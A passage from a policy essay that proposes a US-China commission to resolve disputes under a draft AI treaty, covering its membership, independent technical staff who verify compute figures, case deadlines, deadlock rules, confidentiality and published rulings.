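The choice of **members** depends on whose consent the agreement needs. The United States and China would both have to take part, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has a body with clear authority to evaluate the most advanced models. An American executive order of June 2026 began to set up a classified evaluation process focused on cybersecurity, but it is voluntary and incomplete, and several agencies are competing to lead it. In China, at least eight government and military bodies have an interest in the subject. Each government should therefore name one technical agency to prepare its position and carry out what the commission agrees.

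The White House announced the current US-China talks as a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council announced them as an "AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, but the draft treaty uses "superintelligence" to mean a system capable of destroying humanity. Commissioners would need to agree on what such terms mean before they could decide a case. Countries that host a disputed data centre should also attend the relevant meetings, but giving each a veto would make agreement harder.

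Independent technical staff should establish the facts. They could report how much compute a company used, whether one run started from another, or how much a tool improves a score. The commissioners would interpret the rules but could not change the staff's findings. To build confidence in the staff, both governments could first let them measure several runs of known size, much as the joint nuclear tests allowed each side to check its methods.

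The deadlines should cover the whole process, not only the first reply. The accused government could have five days to reply, as in the draft, followed by 14 days for a technical report and 30 for the commissioners, so a case would take at most seven weeks.

The agreement must also specify what happens if the commissioners still disagree. It could bar both countries from starting another run of the disputed kind until the commissioners decide. In the fine-tuning case, laboratories in both countries would have to keep fine-tuning of each old model below 10^23 FLOP in total. Both sides would then lose something from a deadlock, but a government could exploit the rule by challenging a technique that its rival depended on more. A time limit on the restriction would reduce that risk but would also encourage the accused government to wait for the restriction to expire.

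Discussions should be confidential, and companies' records should stay on their premises. The technical staff could examine the student's training data there and tell the commissioners only the total and the source of the examples. This would not protect every secret, but few people from a rival country would see the most valuable information.

The commission should publish its rulings, because a private laboratory cannot follow a counting rule it is not allowed to read. The United States and the Soviet Union could keep their dismantling procedures secret because their own governments carried them out. Each published ruling could explain the rule and give an anonymized example. Laboratories should also be able to request a ruling before they begin a project. The draft already lets researchers ask where the limits on research lie, and the parties could extend this service to questions about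 compute.

Governments will keep issuing national compliance reports, and a commission should not try to stop them. The governments could agree to leave a new case out of these reports until the seven weeks had passed, except in an emergency. After that, either government could publish its own verdict if it included the technical staff's findings. If China then called the three fine-tuning runs a breach and the United States called them legal, readers in other countries could see that both accepted the total of 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP and disagreed only about what counted as a run.
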